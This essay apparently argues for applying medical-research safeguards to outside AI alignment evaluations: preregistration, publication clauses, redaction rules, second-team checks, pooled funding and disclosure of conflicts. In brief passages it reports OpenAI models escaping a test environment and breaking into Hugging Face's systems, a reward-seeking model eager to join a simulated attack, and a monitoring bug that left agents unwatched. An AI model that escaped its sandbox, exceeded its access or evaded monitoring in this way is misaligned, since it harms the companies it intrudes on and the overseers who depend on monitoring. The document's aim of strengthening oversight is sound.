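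A hash proves only that a plan existed when it was sealed, so a dishonest evaluator could seal ten different plans and later open the one that fits its results. To prevent this, the register would have to show how many sealed plans belong to each evaluation and open all of them by a fixed date. On the Open Science Framework, a website where scientists commonly preregister studies, researchers can keep a plan hidden until they choose to publish it. A register with that rule would not expose a plan whose results never came out. Meta's election study had the same weakness.

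Some information may have to stay secret permanently. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* warns that a promise to publish could force researchers to release dangerous findings, and that silence after a registration could itself reveal something. Broad descriptions would help, such as "biological misuse" instead of the particular technique. The evaluator should need the agreement of someone outside both organisations to keep information secret permanently, because otherwise the exception could become the norm.

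*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmark results for private models. Such a system might eventually also be able to certify that the evaluator tested the registered version of a model, which outsiders must now take on trust.

### Who would run and enforce it

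Carro and colleagues say their proposed protocol will need an institution to keep its preregistrations and results, but do not suggest one. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for outside evaluators, is an obvious candidate. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, asks evaluators to be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. A register would put much of that into practice.

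The Forum's independence is in dispute. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's members have substantial ties to the AI industry through donors and former employees, and that its independence standard ignores pending job offers and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These serious objections to the standard would matter a great deal if the Forum decided which entries could stay secret, but they matter less if it only runs a register that automatically dates and publishes each entry. Evaluators could avoid the problem by registering entries on an existing site such as the Open Science Framework and leaving decisions on secrecy to a separate panel.

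Registration is harder to enforce in AI than in medicine. Medical journals can refuse an unregistered trial, and the FDA can fine a company, though it rarely tries. AI evaluators can publish reports on their own websites without an editor's approval. A government body might eventually approve models based on registered tests, but the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) thinks the science is too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

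Vaccaro wants conferences to ask authors whether they preregistered, and wants funders to make preregistration a condition of grants. For evaluations of unreleased models, the rule would work better in the developer's access agreement. If the few frontier developers agreed to grant access only to registered evaluations, a nonprofit would have to register its evaluation to get access to the model. The developers could secretly break this promise, but evaluators and their staff would know.

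A register of outside evaluations would have the advantage of being small. It might begin with a few dozen entries, whereas ClinicalTrials.gov has more than half a million, so one employee could write to every evaluator whose report was late. Somebody would also have to compare finished reports with their plans, which medical journals often failed to do. *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans* (Clemens and Mahajan, 2026) examines whether AI could help with such checks in economics.

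### Preregistration in machine learning up to 2026

Machine learning researchers have discussed preregistration for years, but it hasn't become normal practice. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) described such checks as "utterly absent" from its field. It also questioned whether researchers could copy medicine's version directly, because they develop models through so much trial and error. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggested that researchers who can't name their final settings in advance could instead register the procedure they will use to choose them. By then, major conferences had held several workshops for preregistered work only. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) extended the idea to predictive models.

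AI research venues still did not require preregistration when *Reproducibility* (2025) argued that they should. Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

Gringras's own study shows that preregistration is feasible. It tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, with 60,112 scored answers. Gringras specified in advance that differences of up to 2 percentage points would count as unimportant. The models were run inside three kinds of software. Two stayed within that margin on average, and the third lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. Fixing the margin beforehand is important in safety work because a developer may want to dismiss a real but awkward difference as too small to matter. Preregistration did not remove every source of bias, however. Gringras built the testing system mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models, and therefore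 asks for an independent team to repeat the work with a system built using a different model.

According to Carro and colleagues, the UK government's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it used preregistration to speed up evaluations while maintaining their quality. This is encouraging, but outsiders can check whether evaluations followed their plans only if the institute publishes those plans.

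The newest standards move in the same direction. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start, and to record every change they make as they refine a test, with the reason and its effect. But it doesn't cover two of the main methods of alignment research, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

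The protocol by Carro and colleagues covers more kinds of test and has six phases. At the end of the third phase, evaluators deposit a dated plan, either publicly or privately, and the final report must explain any departures from it. The team tried the protocol on five existing studies and a hypothetical one. These trials show that people can fill in the forms, but they don't show that the protocol makes results more reliable.

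*Registered reports* add peer review to ordinary preregistration. Reviewers judge the plan before anyone knows the results, and a journal that accepts it promises to publish whatever the researchers find, as long as they follow the plan. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, argued for this format in research on language technology. It would suit a confirmatory alignment study because the nonprofit would be promised publication before it could know whether the developer would like the result. Reviewers could also catch a bad measure in time to replace it. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that people often use "preregistration" without saying whether they mean this reviewed version, which demands far more work.

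Experience in other fields gives reason to keep expectations of preregistration modest. Few life scientists preregister, according to Abreu (2026), in *When and how is preregistration in experimental biology worth the effort?*. In a recent study of animal research, 22 preregistered papers averaged 0.79 for reporting quality, against 0.64 for other papers by the same authors and 0.59 for papers in the same journals. But Mody, Zahara and colleagues (2026), in *PREreview of Preregistration Works*, note that the sample was small and that teams who volunteer to preregister may be more careful anyway. The psychologist Conway (2026), in *I’ve Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration*, cites a larger comparison of 193 matched pairs of studies, in which preregistration did not improve reporting. Both comparisons measure reporting quality, not whether preregistration makes sponsored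 studies less favourable to the sponsor. The drug trials remain the best evidence on that question.

### Speed, changing models and cheap reruns

Evaluators often have little time. Until recently, they tended to receive the final version of a model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Carro and colleagues accept that their protocol doesn't suit very short timelines, and *Reproducibility* acknowledges that preregistration can cause stress and lengthen projects. But most of a plan doesn't depend on the model, so a nonprofit can choose and register its measures, scenarios and grader months ahead, then add the model's version number on the day it gets access. Evaluators who spend months inside a company have even less reason to skip preregistration.

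A developer may also change its model during the study. Vaccaro's template allows plans with several stages, if the researchers write the rules for moving between them in advance. Our nonprofit could promise to finish testing the original copies, repeat the main test on any replacement and report both results. The developer could then keep improving its model, but any bad result would still be reported.

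The economist John Horton and colleagues raised a more fundamental objection, arguing that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. A researcher can run 50 versions in an afternoon and then register the one that worked. Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary, since nothing else discourages people from searching for a good result. The template asks researchers to disclose their earlier trials and confirm that they have not started collecting data. A dishonest researcher can lie about both, though lying would be riskier than saying nothing.

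Unreleased models offer better protection against private trials, because an outside evaluator can't test one before the developer provides it. If the register shows both the date of access and the date of the plan, readers can see how long the evaluator had to run private trials before writing the plan. The developer, however, can run any test it knows about as often as it likes. The nonprofit should therefore write its own scenarios and keep them from the developer until both copies of the model are fixed.

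Some machine learning researchers would prefer to rely on open code, since anyone who doubts a cheap experiment can run it again. Vaccaro answers that the code lets others repeat the final analysis but does not show them the analyses the researchers abandoned. If the model is unreleased, outsiders cannot repeat even the final analysis, because they would have the code but not the model.

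## Publication guarantees, independent funding and disclosure in alignment research

A nonprofit can preregister a study of an unreleased model and follow its plan exactly, but still be unable to publish the result because its contract with the developer forbids it. Medicine's other safeguards address such contracts, whether others can check the work, and researchers' financial and personal ties.

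### A model publication clause

Betty Dong's contract let a drug company withhold its consent to publication without giving a reason. A better contract would promise publication in advance and list the only exceptions. Take the imaginary nonprofit that tests whether a training method makes a model more honest. Its agreement with the developer might contain these terms:

1. The nonprofit will publish a report within 90 days of finishing the work, whatever the result. If the developer ends the work early, the nonprofit will report what it had found by then.
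2. The developer receives one draft and has 20 working days to point out errors and request redactions.
3. It may request redactions only to protect trade secrets, personal or customers' data, or information that would help someone attack its systems or cause serious harm. Each request must name the ground and explain the harm.
4. The developer cannot change or remove a conclusion. The nonprofit may always say whether the evidence supported the developer's claim, contradicted it or was insufficient.
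5. The nonprofit marks every redaction, names its ground, and says how much the conclusions depend on the missing material.
6. If the two sides disagree about a redaction, an arbiter whom both chose before the work began reads the passage and decides within 10 working days.

Suppose the draft says that the method used 40,000 conversations written by another model and reduced the rate of lying only from 20% to 19%. The developer could remove the number and source of the conversations as trade secrets, but not the 19%, which is the result. The report would state that two details of the training are missing and that the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Review and arbitration would take at most 30 working days, or six weeks, which is within the 30 to 60 days that medical journal editors accept.

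Much of this follows the minimum conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum published in September 2026. They give evaluators full editorial control and allow only a time-limited redaction process, restricted to "critical interests" in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. They also include protection against retaliatory lawsuits, which Dong's university did not give her. But they don't specify how many days the redaction process can last or who would settle disputes, although evaluators could speak directly to a company's board. "Intellectual property" could cover almost anything a developer knows about its own model, so the clause above requires the developer to explain the harm.

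The fourth term fits Apollo Research's proposal, published later that month, that evaluators publicly test a developer's safety claims. If the developer has written down a claim before the work starts, a report that omits the verdict on it is obviously incomplete. Apollo also warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about developing models, which a publication clause can't fix. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls on developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt, with regular updates on their progress.

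A developer can refuse to sign a publication guarantee and withhold access to its model. Charnock and colleagues discuss a compromise called an exit clause, which would let the developer block the findings but not the fact that the assessment took place. Suppose that 30 of 100 assessments find a serious problem, and that developers block 24 of those reports and 7 of the other 70. Only 6 of the 69 published reports (9%) would then describe a serious problem, even though 30% of all the assessments found one. But readers who knew about all 31 blocked reports could work out that a blocked report usually described a serious problem.

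An exit clause might therefore be acceptable in a first pilot, as long as every exit is public. But it is still a veto, and Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers should guarantee not to block findings. A developer that wants outsiders to believe a favourable report has a reason to give this guarantee, because the report is less credible if the developer could have suppressed an unfavourable one.

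The arbiter may be the hardest part to arrange. The safety committee that can hear Transluce's disputes with OpenAI is independent of the company's executives but not of OpenAI. A retired judge with a technical adviser could arbitrate if both sides shared the cost and neither could dismiss the judge during the project.

### Trade secrets and dangerous information

Developers may give both reasons for the same redaction, but the two need different rules. Publishing a trade secret mainly harms the company that owns it. That company knows best what the secret is worth, but it has a reason to exaggerate. Most trade secrets lose value as rivals catch up, so a redaction made to protect one could lapse after a year unless the developer persuades the arbiter to extend it.

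Publishing dangerous information harms the public, and a developer may misjudge what is dangerous. It might publish an impressive demonstration that a careful evaluator would hold back, or call an embarrassing weakness dangerous and withhold it.

Some of these dangers are temporary. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the company took less than 24 hours to fix one bug that had left some agents' work unmonitored. Once a company has fixed a weakness, the evaluator can usually describe it safely. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is reasonable if the time is limited. In computer security, Google's Project Zero team normally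 gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw.

Other dangers remain even after the model is fixed. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen more deadly, that explanation will never be safe to publish. The evaluator could report publicly that the model has this ability and give the details only to a government body that can handle them.

The hardest cases involve both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's autumn assessment that was commercially sensitive and could also have helped other developers go faster. If each reason had its own rules, Anthropic would have to choose between calling the details a trade secret, which would keep them hidden for about a year, and calling them dangerous, which could keep them hidden longer but only if someone outside the company agreed.

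### Checks by a second team

Some of the best corrections in medicine came from second teams that reanalyzed the original data, as happened with Study 329, a trial of paroxetine. To do the same in alignment research, a second team would need the prompts, the model's full answers and written reasoning, the grades, the code and a fixed copy of the model.

Secrecy makes evaluations hard to check even inside one organisation. METR lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see what an unreleased model writes, and its staff refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". These precautions are sensible, but they stop most of METR's staff from checking their colleagues' work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff who do not work inside the developer review evaluators' findings from time to time. This would require an exception to rules like METR's.

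In summer 2026, two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They had six days on site at OpenAI, could not query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The two nonprofits worked as one team, so neither provided an independent check on the other. A second team could have reread a sample of the records the agents had analysed.

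When a developer can't release data, several arrangements can partly replace it:

- The second team reads a random sample at the developer's office, on the developer's computers, and takes no copies.
- The second team writes its own analysis code, the developer runs it on all the data, and only the totals leave the building.
- The first team publishes a hash of its records on the day it finishes, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed before the second team arrives.
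- The first team publishes the records after the developer releases or retires the model.

A small sample can be enough to check the grading. Suppose the first team graded 2,000 answers and counted 100 lies, a rate of 5%. The second team rereads 300 of the 1,900 answers graded honest and finds no lies. The upper 95% confidence limit for missed lies is about 3 / 300, or 1%, which would be 19 of the 1,900. If the first team was right about the 100 lies, the true rate is unlikely to be above 6%.

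The second team can't find lies by rereading if the first team's prompts never provoked them. To find those lies, it needs access to the model and the freedom to design its own tests. Charnock and colleagues describe Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking Anthropic model that was very willing to take part in a simulated attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in it. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, developers should use several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree.

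Every extra team adds a risk of leaks, and there are few qualified evaluators. Sharing only a sample of the data reduces the risk of leaks, since training data of this kind is mainly sensitive in bulk, according to Apollo, as cited by Charnock and colleagues. To save staff time, a second team could check one report in five. An outsider should pick the reports at random after the first team has finished, so that every team has to work as if someone will check its report.

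### Pooled funds and the choice of projects

A nonprofit that might lose its income after publishing a critical report has a reason to soften the report. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions therefore call for funding that evaluators can expect to keep even if their findings are unflattering. A pooled fund can offer this because no single company can cancel a grant.

The largest government-run example is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million. It offers grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon Web Services provides free computing. Its backers include government bodies, charities and AI companies such as Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when total funding reached £27 million. The institute selects projects through an open competition, with advice from outside scientists. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence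 which projects won.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has its own AI Safety Fund. The fund began with more than $10 million from the four companies and several charities, mainly for research on testing models. A separate nonprofit ran it at first, but the Forum took over in 2025. The fund's advisory committee was to include both independent experts and experts from AI companies. The Health Effects Institute, by contrast, keeps its funders' employees off its board.

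Who chooses the research topics matters as much as who awards the grants. If developers chose the topics, they could favor research on how to test models over research on whether their own safety claims are true. Every grant could then be awarded on merit, and the fund would still avoid the questions developers liked least. An independent committee should therefore write the call for proposals, after hearing from developers in public.

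Public money gives the Alignment Project some protection, because the British government has its own interest in knowing whether AI is dangerous. But the government also wants AI companies to invest in the country, and in 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their AI in public services. Opposing interests therefore protect the Alignment Project's research less than they protect the Health Effects Institute's. Charities and governments without large AI industries could provide more balance if they had seats on the committee that chooses the research topics.

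An independent grant doesn't give researchers access to unreleased models. The UK institute depends on developers' cooperation to test models before release, and the researchers it funds need the same cooperation for similar work. Developers could pool access as well as money. For example, each developer in the fund could promise to host four outside teams a year, and the fund would choose the teams. Amazon's free computing shows that companies will contribute something other than cash to a common pool.

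A developer would reasonably object to giving strangers chosen by a committee access to its most valuable secrets. It could keep the right to reject a particular person on security grounds, if it gave the fund its reasons and the fund published the number of rejections. A developer that rejected most applicants would then be easy to spot.

### Disclosure of payments, shares and job offers

Readers can account for the remaining ties only if they know about them. Under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, evaluators publish a checklist alongside their reports. Bak-Coleman points out that the checklist misses recent jobs and pending job offers because it covers only whether staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor.

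One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while the team assessed the company in autumn 2026. The checklist answer was still "No", but METR told readers more than the question required, since Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

The standard also bars the developer under assessment from controlling the evaluator, but does not bar the developer's competitors from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not prevent the assessment. Bak-Coleman has no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a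 competing drug's maker can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

For an alignment nonprofit, a useful disclosure would cover:

- payments from any AI developer in the past four years
- shares and options held by staff, their close families and major donors
- the value of free computing, because "free tokens" could mean a few hundred dollars or several million
- jobs at developers in the past four years and any current talks about one
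- earlier joint research, such as the studies that Apollo Research had already done with OpenAI before it began to assess the company

*Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on a survey of 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, proposes that evaluation reports also state what access the evaluators had, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed their work. Canada's industry department (ISED) has proposed common principles for reporting evaluations in *What information should AI evaluators share?* The principles would also apply to developers' own tests, where the conflict of interest is greatest.

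Experiments on doctors show that disclosing funding can change readers' opinions, though not always helpfully. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent 503 American doctors summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The summaries described trials of high, medium or low quality, and named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health or no funder.

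The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.71). If 50% of doctors were willing to prescribe a drug after an NIH trial, about 34% would be willing after an identical company trial. The doctors discounted excellent company trials about as much as poor ones. Some discount may be reasonable, given the funding effect in real drug trials. But if readers treated AI evaluations this way, they would give a nonprofit little credit for a careful study that a developer had helped fund.

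Readers sometimes make no adjustment for disclosed conflicts of interest. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with peer reviewers at an emergency medicine journal, covering nearly 1,500 manuscripts. Reviewers who saw the authors' conflicts of interest gave the papers almost the same ratings as reviewers who did not.

Disclosure can also make a biased person more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely gave them suggestions. The researchers paid some advisers according to how accurate the volunteers' guesses were, and others according to how high they were.

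| How the adviser earned money | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | about $16 | about $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure led the advisers to exaggerate more. The volunteers discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and may have done so partly because they expected the volunteers to discount their advice.

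Unlike these advisers, evaluators have reputations to protect, and others may check their work. Disclosure can also discourage people from accepting a conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found in *Nothing to Declare* that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict were more likely to avoid it if they had to disclose it. This may be the best reason for an alignment nonprofit to publish its ties. An evaluator who would have to announce a job offer in the report might not discuss one until the work was over.

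Some conflicts call for more than disclosure. Apollo Research keeps anyone with a financial interest in an organisation off its evaluation of that organisation. Some American bank examiners and auditors must wait a year before taking certain jobs at a company they have examined, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists similar "cool off periods" among its protocols. Charnock and colleagues warn that such limits make evaluators harder to recruit. A ban on discussing jobs with the company during an assessment would be much less of a burden, because it would last only a few months.

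### Legal duties to evaluate, publish and protect staff

Most of these safeguards depend on promises, which a developer can later narrow more easily than it could a legal duty. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. When the programme began in November, many safety researchers said it fell far short of the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

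The European Union has gone furthest on outside evaluation. Article 55 of its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most powerful general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment or the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

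The Code also contains a limited publication guarantee. Signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to released models and may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. A company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days, the same limit as in the model clause. But the guarantee applies to models already on the market, where outsiders need it least.

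European officials are also working out what "independent" should mean. In July 2026 the AI Office, which enforces these rules, presented experts from 19 organisations with a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free from a developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Many of today's evaluators might score badly if free computing or dependence on access counted as influence, but a score that ignored both would miss one of the main ways a developer can put pressure on a nonprofit.

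In the United States, state laws do more than federal law. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 (2026) requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with the law's safety rules. But the developer chooses the auditor, and a company can follow all the rules and still have a badly aligned model.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and say how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but it does not require an audit. A company may remove trade secrets and information that would threaten security or public safety, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the removed text for five years. These rules cover the company's own documents, but a developer could accept the same rules in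 its contracts with evaluators, since it already has to follow them.

SB 53 also protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic dangers, but only those whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Outside evaluators who work in a developer's office are not its employees, so this protection probably doesn't cover them. The EU's general whistleblower rules, which have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, are broader and can protect contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees.

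Charnock and colleagues want assessment agreements to let evaluators take serious concerns to the authorities despite confidentiality terms. The agreements would protect evaluators from retaliation by their own organisation as well as by the developer. A nonprofit that fears losing access to a model has its own reason to keep a worried employee quiet.
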